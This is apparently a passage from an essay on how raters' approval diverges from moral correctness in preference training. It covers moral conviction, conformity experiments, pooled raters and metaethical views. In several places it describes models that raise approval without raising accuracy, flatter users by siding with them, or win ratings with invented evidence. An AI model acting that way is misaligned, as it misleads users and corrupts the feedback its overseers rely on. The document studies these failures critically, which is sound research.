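In Wen and colleagues' experiments, false approval rose while correctness barely changed. On moral questions where raters are mostly right, training on their approval could instead improve a model's verdicts on average while leaving the errors that raters can't see. The model could then be fairly accurate and still have a high false approval rate, so an estimate of the moral gap needs the number of wrong verdicts as well as the share of them that raters approve.

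### When the conclusion replaces the argument

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews two decades of research on attitudes that people connect with their basic sense of right and wrong. Psychologists measure the strength of a moral conviction by asking people directly, for instance, how far their feelings about abortion reflect their core moral beliefs. People with stronger convictions on an issue are more likely to regard their position as an objective fact (a correlation of 0.50 over 21 issues) and as valid in every time and culture (0.44). Someone who sees her moral view as a fact will tend to see the opposite verdict as a plain mistake, and may not look for merits in the argument behind it.

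In an experiment that Skitka and colleagues describe, people read about a criminal defendant who had either been killed by vigilantes before he could be tried or been executed by the state after a fair trial. Participants who believed he was guilty thought his death equally fair either way, and those who believed he was innocent thought it equally unfair. The procedure affected their judgment only when his guilt was unclear. If raters treat arguments the way these participants treated trials, the quality of an argument will affect their judgment only when they have no firm view of its conclusion.

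Judging this way isn't necessarily irrational. A trial exists partly to find out whether someone is guilty, so a person who already knows has less need of it. Similarly, a teacher with an answer sheet can mark a sum without reading the working. But a rater with a mistaken moral conviction also feels that she already knows the answer.

Telling raters to assess the reasoning and set aside their own opinion may not help much. After the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, the strength of people's moral convictions on the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court's legitimacy. A developer's guidelines have far less authority than a Supreme Court ruling, but raters, unlike the public, are paid to comply.

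The likelihood-ratio calculation also makes convinced raters look more impartial than they often are, because it assumes that they weigh each argument fairly and differ only in their starting view. People often examine unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones, which is called motivated reasoning. Suppose a rater at 5% treats every argument against her view as having a likelihood ratio of 2 when the true ratio is 5. One argument then moves her only to about 10%, and it takes five independent arguments, rather than two, to bring her above 50%. If she takes arguments for her own side at face value, a balanced debate will leave her more certain than she was before. Discounting opposing arguments further protects her from persuasive errors on the other side, but it also makes her own mistakes harder to correct.

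### Do moral convictions resist pressure?

If convictions protect raters against persuasion, people should be hard to talk out of their moral views. Psychologists have mostly tested this with group pressure, using versions of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing actors give obviously wrong answers.

Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, asked American psychology students for their views on torturing suspected terrorists and kept those who opposed it. In the laboratory, each student believed that she was meeting four others by computer before a group discussion, but the others didn't exist. She saw their opinions one after another and then gave her own. In one condition, all four supported torture. In the second, one of the four slightly opposed it. Afterwards, each student gave her opinion again in private.

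Each extra point of moral conviction (measured from 1 to 5) went with 0.32 points less movement towards supporting torture on a seven-point scale. This relationship held in public and in private, and it remained after Aramovich and colleagues allowed for how certain the students were, how important the issue was to them and how religious their view was.

The group made a much bigger difference. Of the 163 students, 80% expressed less opposition than before. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the average went from −2.28 to −0.20 in front of the group and −0.23 in private. On these figures, a student with the highest possible moral conviction and otherwise average answers would still have moved about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the average student. Having one ally in the group made a difference of 0.86 points, more than the effect of two and a half steps on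 the conviction scale. Moral conviction explained only about 2% of the variation in students' final opinions beyond what the other measures explained.

Some of the average movement may have had nothing to do with the group. Aramovich and colleagues had no comparison group that simply answered twice, and because they kept only opponents of torture, some drift towards the middle was likely anyway. The difference that one ally made suggests the group did matter. But the students already held their convictions rather than being assigned them, so some other trait that convinced students shared could explain why they moved less.

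Skitka and colleagues cite this study among others when they conclude that moral conviction seems to protect people from peer pressure, but the numbers support only the weaker claim that convinced people give way somewhat less. The effect was also limited in related work that Aramovich and colleagues discuss. Students with strong moral convictions said they would be more willing to speak out when most of their fellow students disagreed with them, but the effect disappeared when researchers looked at the students' behavior.

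An experiment with a comparison group shows that other people's answers can sway moral judgments even when nearly everyone agrees. Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, put moral dilemmas to 120 Polish adults over Zoom. Some answered alone, while others answered aloud after four actors had all given the less common answer. The actors shifted answers toward their own on all eight test dilemmas, by 8 to 18 percentage points, though the shift was statistically significant on only four. Nobody who answered alone said it was acceptable to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others, but 15% of those who heard the actors accept it did.

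The shift was about as large for this dilemma as for the ones that divided people, so unanimous agreement beforehand didn't obviously protect against it. But Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues didn't ask for private opinions afterwards, so some participants may have gone along with the group without believing it. They also didn't measure conviction, and they leave open whether people would give way as readily on abortion.

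Another experiment used cases chosen to be unclear. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, asked 103 people to judge privately whether someone who had done something mildly objectionable was mainly a good or a bad person. About two weeks later, participants judged the same 20 cases in a room with three actors, who always gave the opposite of the participant's earlier answer. Participants reversed 43% of their verdicts. They reversed fewer when the person had hurt someone (32%) than when the person had been unfair (52%). In a second study, set in virtual reality, participants reversed 30% of verdicts when they believed humans controlled the other figures and 26% when they believed an AI did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

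These percentages overstate the effect of pressure, because some people would have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, and there was no comparison group to show how many. Still, they fit the idea that people are easiest to sway when they have no firm view. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of experiments, also fits this idea. It concludes that the order in which people read moral dilemmas probably affects their verdicts on borderline cases but leaves some other verdicts stable. It finds little good evidence for the better-known claim that disgusting smells or films make people's moral judgments harsher.

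Few experiments compare moral judgments directly with checkable ones. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) did so with 132 preschool children, who judged moral transgressions, breaches of convention and the lengths of lines, first alone and then after watching two other children give wrong answers. The children conformed on all three tasks, but more on conventions than on morality or line length. The reported results give no sign that moral judgments resisted pressure better than judgments of line length did.

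The kind of verdict may also matter. *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (Bostyn and Roets, 2017) reports two studies in which people readily followed a majority that put moral rules first but hardly followed one that put consequences first. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since three of their four significant shifts were towards sacrificing someone for a greater benefit.

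None of these experiments quite matches the situation of a rater, who usually works alone and reads one model's argument. The imaginary students in the torture experiment gave no reasons, whereas a model can give many. Still, the experiments suggest that moral convictions are less fixed than a prior of 5% or 95% implies. If so, conviction protects raters from persuasion less than the calculation suggests, and a persuasive model could win false approval even on questions where raters start with firm and correct views. The experiments don't show whether the convictions that resist pressure are the right ones. Aramovich and colleagues could test only opponents of torture, because too few of their students supported it, but a convinced supporter might resist a group of opponents just as stubbornly.

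### Strong views about facts, weak views about morals

People sometimes hold opinions about facts at least as firmly as opinions about morality. Some factual questions, such as which inauguration crowd was larger, have become tests of political loyalty. Others, such as whether torture works, are closely tied to a moral question. In two survey experiments reported in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022), only a small minority of American respondents endorsed the argument that torture doesn't work. *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action* reports that believing torture works strongly predicts favouring it, even after allowing for other traits known to affect support.

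This association may arise because people favour torture if they think it works, or because they think it works if they already favour it. In the second case, raters' moral convictions would also distort their judgment of the facts behind a verdict. A model could then win approval by falsely claiming that torture had foiled a particular plot. Fact-checking might not expose the claim, because the raters most inclined to accept the verdict would be the least inclined to look the claim up, and they might be unwilling to conclude that it was false.

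Raters have no strong view on many moral questions. Skitka and colleagues stress that moral conviction is a feature of a person's attitude rather than of the topic. One person's position on abortion may be a deep moral commitment while another's is closer to a practical preference, and within a few decades many people came to see smoking as a moral issue rather than a matter of taste. Developers also can't easily use a questionnaire about general values to predict which raters hold such convictions. *Values in Context* (2025) suggests that these questionnaires may predict which side people take better than whether they hold that position as a moral conviction.

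Raters probably have weak convictions about the funeral bill, at least if they have never had a similar quarrel. They may think both that a richer sibling should pay more and that equal shares are fair, and end up near 50%. On such questions they are about as open to persuasion as Wen and colleagues' readers were, and they have no passage to consult.

It therefore makes more sense to adjust for how strongly raters feel about each question than to apply one adjustment to all of morality. To estimate the adjustment, researchers could measure false approval on disputed factual questions with clear answers, such as whether crime rose or fell in a given period, and record how sure each rater was beforehand. That would show how often convinced raters approve wrong answers they agree with and how often a good argument changes their minds. The results would be a better guide to ratings on abortion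 or torture than results from code, but still an imperfect one, because a rater who is wrong about crime can in principle be shown the figures, and moral questions have no such figures.

### Hired raters and users with a stake

The convictions of hired raters and users lead to different errors. A hired rater reading about strangers may have a firm view about inheritance or divorce, but she gains nothing whichever side the model takes, and she may give each answer only a few minutes. A user asking about her own quarrel has a stake in the answer. If the model says she was wrong, she may owe someone an apology or money, and she may have asked hoping to hear that she doesn't.

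A hired rater's conviction pushes the model towards a fixed verdict. If most raters believe that richer siblings should pay more, the model will learn to say so to both siblings in a dispute. When users rate answers about their own disputes, their stake in the outcome pushes the model towards siding with whoever is asking. Suppose the two people in each of 100 family disputes consult a model, and each believes they are in the right and approves an answer that agrees. A model that always sides with the user gets 200 approvals. If exactly one person is in the wrong in each dispute, 100 of those approvals are for wrong verdicts.

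Describing each dispute from both sides would therefore expose the model that flatters users, but not the one that learned a mistaken principle from hired raters. Most research on sycophancy concerns only flattery, including Sharma and colleagues' finding that matching a user's beliefs predicts which answers people prefer, and experiments on users who receive flattering moral advice.

One advantage users have over hired raters is that they know more of the facts. The sister may know that her brother paid for the nursing home, while a hired rater sees only what she chose to type. A user with little at stake might therefore be a better judge than a stranger. But when the sister has left out an inconvenient fact, knowing it doesn't make her more likely to mark the answer down.

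### What pooling raters can and cannot do

Developers collect judgments from many raters, which removes some kinds of error. Suppose each rater judges 70% of moral verdicts correctly and raters make their mistakes independently. A majority of three raters is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. With enough raters, the majority is almost always right.

Now suppose the raters share their convictions, so they are all right about the same 70% of verdicts and wrong about the same 30%. A majority of eleven is still right only 70% of the time, and adding more raters doesn't change that. These raters always agree, while any two of the independent raters agree on only 58% of verdicts. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the group whose majority verdicts are less accurate.

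Disagreement among raters is more informative than agreement. If 60 raters approve a verdict and 40 reject it, and the question has a definite answer, at least 40 of the 100 are mistaken. If all 100 approve it, either none or all of them are mistaken.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyse a different cause of shared error. They suggest that raters who work under prolonged strain, for instance because they read distressing material all day for low pay, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If raters' state shifts their preferences in this way, the average choice becomes

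*p* = *p*₀ + *fδ*

where *p*₀ is the chance that raters would choose an answer under normal conditions, *f* is the share of judgments that raters make under strain, and *δ* is how much strain changes that chance. If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of choosing a comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points. The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula, so hiring more of them under the same conditions leaves the 3 points in place.

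Raters who work under the same conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of raters by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of raters in each cluster, such as those at one contractor, and *ρ* is how strongly their judgments correlate. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise, but it doesn't cause the 3-point shift, which would remain even if all the raters judged independently.

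Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. They have no data from raters, their numbers are illustrative, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from people who compare chatbot answers. But their point about agreement doesn't depend on whether they are right about strain, because checks that compare raters with one another can't remove an error that all the raters share, whatever its cause.

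The same algebra applies to moral conviction, where the shift may be larger and won't go away when raters rest. Suppose 40% of raters are convinced of a verdict and choose it 95% of the time, while the other 60% have no view and split evenly. Overall, raters choose it 68% of the time, so a minority has determined which way the data lean. By the reweighting formula for preference training, a model that gave this verdict half the time before training would give it 68% of the time at a training pressure of 1 and 95% of the time at a pressure of 4. Someone reading the trained model's answers couldn't tell that most raters had no opinion.

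Raters are especially likely to share convictions if developers recruit them from similar backgrounds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier findings that people's beliefs and identities influence which remarks they label as toxic, and that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, university-educated and younger people. With wider recruitment, raters would disagree on some questions where a narrower pool would agree. Those disagreements would show the developer where at least one group must be wrong, but not which one, and averaging the groups' choices would still favour whichever group had more members in the pool.

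Some quality checks could make matters worse. If nine out of ten raters share a mistaken conviction, the tenth will look careless because she keeps disagreeing with the rest, and a developer who drops raters with low agreement will drop her and keep the nine. In arithmetic, a few test sums with known answers would show that she was right. For moral verdicts, the developer can ask her to explain her reasoning and may find it convincing, but the people who read her explanation may share the nine's conviction.

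## Allowing for views on which approval helps make a moral verdict correct

A rater who disagrees with nine others can be right only if something besides majority opinion settles the question. In arithmetic, 7 + 5 would still equal 12 even if every rater approved the answer 13. Both reasons given so far for expecting more error in morality, the lack of outside correction and raters' strong convictions, assume that moral questions also have correct answers that raters can miss. Many philosophers think people's attitudes are part of what makes an act right or wrong. If so, approval can't differ from correctness as much in morality as it can in arithmetic, and both reasons may exaggerate the gap.

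On some views, approval helps make a moral verdict correct, roughly as usage makes a spelling correct. One person can misspell "colour", but the British can't all be misspelling it, because their usage sets the correct spelling. If morality resembles spelling, it doesn't need correction from outside, and a conviction that nearly everyone shares helps set the standard. The resemblance would also explain why approval follows correctness, which is the explanation needed to answer Street's dilemma. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks people know many things that nobody can verify, grants that it would be unsurprising for us to have some moral insight if moral facts were facts about what we would value under idealised conditions.

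How much this shrinks the gap depends on whose approval counts and under what conditions they give it.

### When actual approval counts

On the simplest view, a verdict is correct for a person if she approves of it. The false approval rate is then zero by definition. But this view also makes the sister right that her brother wronged the family and the brother right that he didn't, so a model that flatters them both makes no mistake. Philosophers rarely defend the view in this form because it implies that nobody can be mistaken about morality.

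Cultural relativists hold that a society's approval, rather than an individual's, helps make a moral verdict correct. Huemer (2008) points out in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that many cultures have accepted slavery, infanticide and polygamy. This troubles philosophers who believe in a single moral truth, but a relativist concludes that moral truth varies between societies.

Under relativism, the false approval rate can still be above zero. Suppose a verdict is correct in a society if most of its members accept it, and 70% of them think the brother did wrong. If a model tells 100 typical members that he did nothing wrong, about 30 will approve, and all 30 will be mistaken. A majority vote of a large, representative sample would get the answer right, so the gap closes for pooled approval. But the raters must come from the society whose standards apply. A developer who hires raters in one country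 to judge family quarrels in another could get the wrong answer every time.

For a relativist, then, the remaining error is like the error in an opinion poll, which developers know how to reduce. But a serious drawback of relativism is that a model trained by raters in a slaveholding society would be correct to defend slavery there, and an abolitionist would be wrong until she had persuaded the majority. Most philosophers who tie correctness to approval avoid this result by counting only the approval of people who are better placed to judge.

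### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, this imaginary observer has six characteristics: she knows every nonmoral fact, can picture everything vividly (which Firth called omnipercipience), and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The account would be circular if she approved of acts because she already knew they were right, so her knowledge is limited to nonmoral facts.

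On this view, approval is false when the ideal observer wouldn't share it. Many familiar errors arise because people lack one of her qualities. Wen and colleagues' readers accepted invented statistics because they didn't know the facts. A user judging their own quarrel isn't disinterested, and a person whose verdict changes with the order of the cases isn't consistent.

Requiring the observer to be normal has the opposite effect, because it protects any bias that people would keep even when informed, impartial and calm. Most people think it much worse to ignore a child drowning in front of them than to ignore a starving child far away. If an ideal observer would react the same way, they are right on Firth's view.

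On this view, the gap could be zero, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Raters don't have to be omniscient as long as they approve what an omniscient person would. They probably do in the case of the poisoned dog, but they may not in the case of the funeral bill if nobody has told them about the nursing home.

### Lewis on what we would value

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) puts us in the observer's place by defining a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan (2021) explains that valuing something here means desiring to desire it. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette but wish she didn't, in which case she desires it without valuing it. The ideal conditions are a kind of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person fully imagines what the thing would be like.

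Approval can go wrong in two ways on this account. The sister may approve of the verdict against her brother because it feels good to win, while wishing she cared less about winning. Her approval then reflects something she desires but doesn't value. Or she may sincerely want to care about strict equality between siblings, but only because she has never imagined being the one who visited their mother every week. Lewis stresses that his theory, though subjective, doesn't make our beliefs about value automatically true.

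Under ideal conditions, however, the theory implies that approval can't be mistaken. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes Lewis's claim that values couldn't possibly differ from what we are disposed to value. Her counterexample is a person who cares about having very clean and tidy surroundings but doubts that this has great value. She concludes that Lewis hasn't successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, though philosophers might still adopt it as a reform of that concept. If the ordinary concept is the one that matters, even ideally informed approval could fail to match what is valuable.

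The theory is also hard to apply to a verdict like the one on the brother. It defines values, such as fairness and gratitude, but a verdict often depends on how to weigh one value against another. Nolan notes that Lewis declined to give an account of this weighing in the paper and believed that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If the funeral question depends on such a conflict, it may have no single correct answer for raters to miss.

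Another difficulty is who "we" are. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes a recurring problem for such theories, that people's responses may not converge. According to Nolan, Lewis allowed that in the limiting case a person who talks about what is valuable may be speaking only for himself. Suppose that under ideal conditions 60% of people would value strict equality between siblings and 40% wouldn't. If each group speaks only for itself, a model that gives everyone the same answer about its value will be wrong for one group, however carefully its developers collect approval.

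Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from the same symposium as Lewis's paper, makes reason part of the ideal conditions. For him, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. His example is that there is something desirable about relieving someone's pain when you can. All rational creatures who reasoned by these principles would form the desires that make acts right, so Smith has an answer to the problem of convergence.

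Smith accepts that there may be no valid principles of this kind. Every judgment that an act is right would then, strictly speaking, be false, although he thinks we might prefer to revise our concept of rightness. If all the verdicts are wrong, the false approval rate (the share of wrong verdicts that raters approve) equals the overall approval rate. A developer who raised overall approval from 60% to 75% would then raise the false approval rate from 60% to 75% too.

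Smith also doubts that arithmetic and morality differ as much as people suppose. When someone asks for 7 + 5, we answer "12" ultimately because of a disposition that we must take for granted. We regard the rules of arithmetic as justified without a deeper foundation, so he sees no reason to demand one for moral rules. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a standard that rests on human dispositions must be arbitrary. But it doesn't narrow the gap between approval and correctness, because a person who answers 13 has made a mistake under the rule she was trying to follow.

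### Street's constructivism

Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept under certain conditions or from a certain standpoint. In Street's version, the standpoint is each person's own. On her definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for someone to act if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) turn this into a more exact account of "ought", on which "ought" claims are true because of what our practical commitments entail.

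Approval is false here when it conflicts with the person's other judgments. Suppose a rater believes that people who have already helped in other ways owe less money. She approves the verdict against the brother, then learns about the nursing home. Given the facts, her own principle counts against the verdict, so her approval was a mistake by her own standard. For a constructivist like Street, this inconsistency is what makes the approval mistaken, rather than just evidence that it is.

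Strong convictions should therefore cause less error on Street's view than on the other views that allow for error, because the rater's convictions are among the judgments against which her beliefs are tested. If a firm belief fits almost everything else the rater thinks about families, it will pass. Even someone who cares only about her own group makes no mistake about her own reasons, provided that her judgments support one another. Kantian constructivists would disagree. As Walden explains, Christine Korsgaard thinks that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to Kant's Categorical Imperative, which rules out acting on principles that one couldn't will everyone to act on, and that specific duties for every person follow from it. Street thinks reasoning as such commits people to very little, and that their reasons depend on the values they happen to start with.

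On Street's view, raters' approval has a further weakness as evidence. Whether the brother had a reason to pay more depends on his own judgments, so approval from a rater or from his sister is evidence only to the extent that their values resemble his. A hundred raters could each approve a verdict that follows from their own values and all be wrong about whether he had that reason.

### Expressivism and the stance-independent view

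Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude or her acceptance of certain norms, not describing a fact. This can make them look like defenders of actual approval, but they don't claim that the attitude makes the act wrong. An expressivist can say that tormenting dogs would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, and in saying so she expresses her own opposition to it. Quasi-realism is Blackburn's name for the project of showing that expressivists may talk about moral truth, including truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

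An expressivist who calls a rater's approval false is therefore making a moral judgment of her own. To work out a false approval rate, she has to decide which verdicts to reject. Another expressivist with different values will reject different verdicts and reach a different rate from the same approvals, even though neither has misread the data. Each can also admit that she might be wrong, in the sense that she might change her mind if she were better informed or more sensitive.

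Giving raters more information won't necessarily close this gap. In a passage that Smith quotes, Blackburn ridicules the hope of proving that people with bad motives must be "reasoning badly, or out of touch with the facts". Blackburn could still call a cruel rater's approval wrong even if the rater were consistent and knew everything relevant.

On the stance-independent view, the gap has no built-in limit because, as Artiga notes, even idealised judgments don't determine the moral facts. Huemer, who defends the view, says an act may be permissible no matter how many people share the intuition that it is wrong. He compares intuitions to observations, which usually correspond to physical facts but don't create them.

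Huemer thinks enough intuitions are accurate to support substantial moral knowledge, so his view doesn't imply that the gap is large. But he also thinks philosophers should discount the intuitions most subject to bias, and he expects them to reject many common moral beliefs as a result. Peter Singer, for instance, suggests that physical distance improperly weakens people's sense that they ought to help others, and Peter Unger argues that the same happens when the suffering is inconspicuous. If either is right, raters who approve the verdict that giving nothing to famine relief is fine may be approving a serious mistake, even if nearly everyone agrees with them.

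| View | What makes a moral verdict correct | What the gap consists in | Could the gap be zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | The person's own actual approval | Nothing | It always is |
| Cultural relativism | Acceptance by the relevant society | Raters who differ from their society, or belong to the wrong one | Yes, for the pooled approval of a representative sample |
| Firth's ideal observer | The approval of an informed, impartial and otherwise normal observer | Ignorance, self-interest, passion and inconsistency | Yes, if raters happen to approve what the observer would |
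| Lewis's dispositional theory | What we would value under ideal conditions (verdicts also require weighing values) | Desires we don't endorse, and poor imaginative acquaintance | Yes, if raters value what they would value under ideal conditions |
| Street's constructivism | Support from the agent's other judgments about reasons | Clashes with those judgments, or raters whose values differ from the agent's | Yes, if approval fits the agent's own judgments |
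| Expressivism | No property that approval supplies; to call a verdict correct is to endorse it | Approval of verdicts that the speaker rejects | Yes, in the eyes of someone who rejects every verdict that raters reject and no others they approve |
| Stance-independent view | Moral facts that don't depend on attitudes | Approval of verdicts that get those facts wrong | Yes, but no agreement among people guarantees it |

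### From actual to idealised approval

Only views that count actual approval close the gap between approval and correctness by definition, and relativism closes it only for pooled approval. Most philosophers who tie correctness to attitudes idealise those attitudes, because they want to explain how people can be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivism appeals to people partly because it promises moral truths that are objective and independent of our actual judgments. That independence also allows a rater to approve a wrong verdict.

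For these philosophers, the gap still exists as the difference between what a hurried rater approves and what she would approve under better conditions. Suppose hurried raters approve 60 of 100 moral verdicts and reject 40. Under ideal conditions, they would withdraw 8 of the approvals and approve 8 of the verdicts they had rejected. By the idealised standard, 40 verdicts are wrong, and the raters approved 8 of those, so the false approval rate is 20%.

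Defenders of the stance-independent view worry that people might remain mistaken even after learning and reflecting as much as possible. If idealised approval is the standard, this can't happen, because whatever people would still approve of under ideal conditions is correct. Raters can still err in ordinary ways, such as by not knowing the facts or by rushing. People in the reading and programming experiments also approved wrong answers when they had limited time and information, so those measurements stay relevant even if morality depends on attitudes.

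Taking idealised approval as the standard doesn't necessarily make the gap smaller. A hurried rater might happen to approve a verdict that is right on the stance-independent view but that she would reject if she were better informed. Her approval would then be an error by the idealised standard but not by the stance-independent one. The opposing case gives a reason to expect less error overall, but it doesn't show that every estimate must go down.

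### Approving an answer and approving an act

A thumbs-up is approval of an answer. If attitudes help make the brother's conduct wrong, the relevant attitude is disapproval of his conduct, and a rater can approve of the answer without disapproving of what he did. She may like how clearly the model set out the dispute, or prefer the answer to a rude one that reached the opposite verdict.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters approve the answer that he did wrong, 35 because they agree with the verdict and 25 because they like the writing. Another 5 agree with the verdict but reject the answer because of its tone, so only 40 of the 100 think he did wrong. If those raters represent their society, a relativist has to say that the verdict is incorrect and that all 60 approvals were false. So even if people's actual attitudes determine which verdicts are correct, a model's answer can get high ratings and still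 be incorrect.

A constructivist can reply that her theory counts judgments about reasons, not thumbs-ups. A rater makes such a judgment when she decides whether the brother had a reason to pay more, so developers could ask raters about the verdict and the writing separately. This is a good reply for future ratings, and it would take only an extra question. But a developer who has recorded only which of two answers a rater preferred can't tell how much of that preference concerned the verdict.

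### Approval that training has produced

Preference training can also teach a model to produce the approval that is supposed to make its verdicts correct. A model could then make its verdicts correct by becoming more persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training raised approval but hardly changed correctness. If the questions had been moral ones, and actual approval had settled the answers, the same result would have counted as an improvement in accuracy. It is hard to believe that accuracy would have improved if the model had won that approval by inventing evidence.

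Constructivists can reasonably reply that every moral attitude has causes, including upbringing and, as Street herself emphasises, natural selection. If influence from something indifferent to moral truth disqualified an attitude, none would be left to build morality from. For constructivists, approval must survive scrutiny in light of the person's other judgments, which usually include a dislike of being manipulated. A rater who learns that training favoured an argument because it won approval may trust her approval less. If she would withdraw it after thinking this through, it never made the verdict correct. Firth can say something similar, because his ideal observer knows every nonmoral fact, including how the model came to make that argument.

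This answer works well when a model has misled someone about a particular case, but less well if models gradually change people's values. Suppose that over twenty years, chatbots persuade most people that they owe their relatives nothing and that there is nothing wrong with being influenced by a machine in this way. These people might then still approve of a selfish verdict after checking it against all their other judgments.

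A constructivist could give priority to the values people held before the chatbots arrived, but she would have to explain why, since upbringing and chance shaped those values too. Or she could accept that people now have different reasons, as they might after a religious conversion. That is consistent, but then approval no longer limits how far a model can lead people from what they once thought right. Lewis saw a related problem in his own theory. He denied that it quite implied that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he admitted that it came "too close for comfort".

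### Would dependence on attitudes make moral truth easier to check?

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could discover the truth more easily in a subject where our attitudes determine it, because what we would care about in hypothetical situations is verifiable. If so, the views in the middle of the table would let us test a moral verdict against something other than another opinion about the same case, which the stance-independent view doesn't allow.

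To run such a check on the verdict about the brother, a researcher would first have to decide which conditions count as ideal and whose responses matter. She would then give those people the facts and both siblings' accounts, with enough time and imaginative detail to understand each side, and see what they approved. A model could predict the result in advance. If it predicted that 80% would clear the brother and only 45% did, it would have been wrong about their informed approval, and anyone could confirm this from the count.

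This would be a kind of outside correction. It tests a psychological claim about what people would approve, and the count doesn't depend on the researcher's own view of the brother. If a moral verdict just is a claim about what people would approve, the test also checks the verdict. But carrying it out faces several obstacles.

Nobody can put people in fully ideal conditions. Researchers can tell people more facts but not all of them, so they have to extrapolate from what people approve when somewhat better informed, and that extrapolation can go wrong. If approval of the verdict falls from 70% to 60% after people read the bank statements and to 50% after they hear from the brother, it might keep falling with more information or rise again when they hear about an old loan he never repaid.

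The order in which people hear each side could also affect their final view. Suppose 62% of those who hear the brother first eventually side with him, compared with 41% of those who hear the sister first, although both groups end up with the same information. Then there is no single answer to what informed people would approve. A researcher could average the two groups, but that would be a further decision about what the ideal conditions are, which she can't make by counting responses.

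Some descriptions of the ideal conditions also rely on moral judgment. A researcher can check whether a person has all the bank statements without making a moral judgment, but whether she is impartial may depend on whether a sister ought to give her brother's interests more weight than a stranger's. On Smith's version, the researcher would also need to know which moral principles are principles of reason, and no poll can establish that. The check is simplest for views like Lewis's or Street's, although it may then give a different result for each person.

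A correct prediction might still not give people everything they want from asking a moral question. Svavarsdóttir imagines an oracle who tells people what is valuable. If people ask only to get the right answer, the oracle saves them the work. But they may want to go through the thinking and feeling themselves, and then the oracle is as unwelcome as someone who names the killer when you are on the first page of a thriller. She suggests that defenders of dispositional theories should understand the question in this second way, as one people want to work through themselves. A developer measuring false approval could still use the oracle's answers, but the sister might get little from a model that told her only what she would eventually think.

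Finally, the check assumes that attitudes determine moral truth, and Bentham's Bulldog observes that this assumption presumably can't itself be verified. A defender of the stance-independent view can accept every result of the experiment and still deny that it settles whether the brother did wrong. So morality is in principle easier to check on these views, but that can't help anyone decide whether to adopt one of them.

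### Combining the views

Someone who can't decide between the views could average their implications, weighted by how likely she thinks each view is. The following figures are invented. Let her credence be 0.5 that moral facts are stance-independent, 0.3 that idealised approval determines them, and 0.2 that raters' actual approval does. Suppose that she estimates false approval rates of 30%, 20% and 0% for the same set of ratings. Her expected rate is

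0.5 × 30% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 21%

The result depends heavily on the credences. If she moves 0.1 from actual approval to the stance-independent view, it rises to 24%.

Each view sorts the verdicts into right and wrong differently, so the three rates are shares of different sets of wrong verdicts. This matters even in a small example. Take the 100 verdicts of which raters approved 60:

| What determines correctness | Credence | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts that raters approved | False approval rate |
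|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance-independent facts | 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Idealised approval | 0.3 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Actual approval | 0.2 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

On average, she should expect 45 wrong verdicts, of which raters approved 9.9. Dividing 9.9 by 45 gives 22%, slightly more than the 21% she got by averaging the rates, because the view with the highest rate also has the most wrong verdicts. A user who has just read an approved verdict would instead want the chance that it is wrong, which is 9.9 out of the 60 approved verdicts, or 16.5%.

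Averaging also requires "error" to mean the same thing on each view, and it isn't obvious that it does. On the stance-independent view, the rater has missed a fact that exists whatever she thinks, while on an idealised view she has departed from what she, or someone like her, would approve under better conditions. One could object that these are different kinds of error, so they can't meaningfully be added together.

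The objection doesn't prevent us from calculating an expected error rate. Suppose a teacher has lost the answer key to a test and has two possible replacements. A pupil has 7 mistakes according to one key and 3 according to the other. If the teacher thinks each key is equally likely to be the real one, she can expect 5 mistakes, even if the keys come from textbooks that define the subject differently. Similarly, someone can be unsure whether a verdict is correct by the standard proper to morality, whatever that turns out to be. On all three views, a wrong verdict is one that fails that standard, so the calculation can cover all three.

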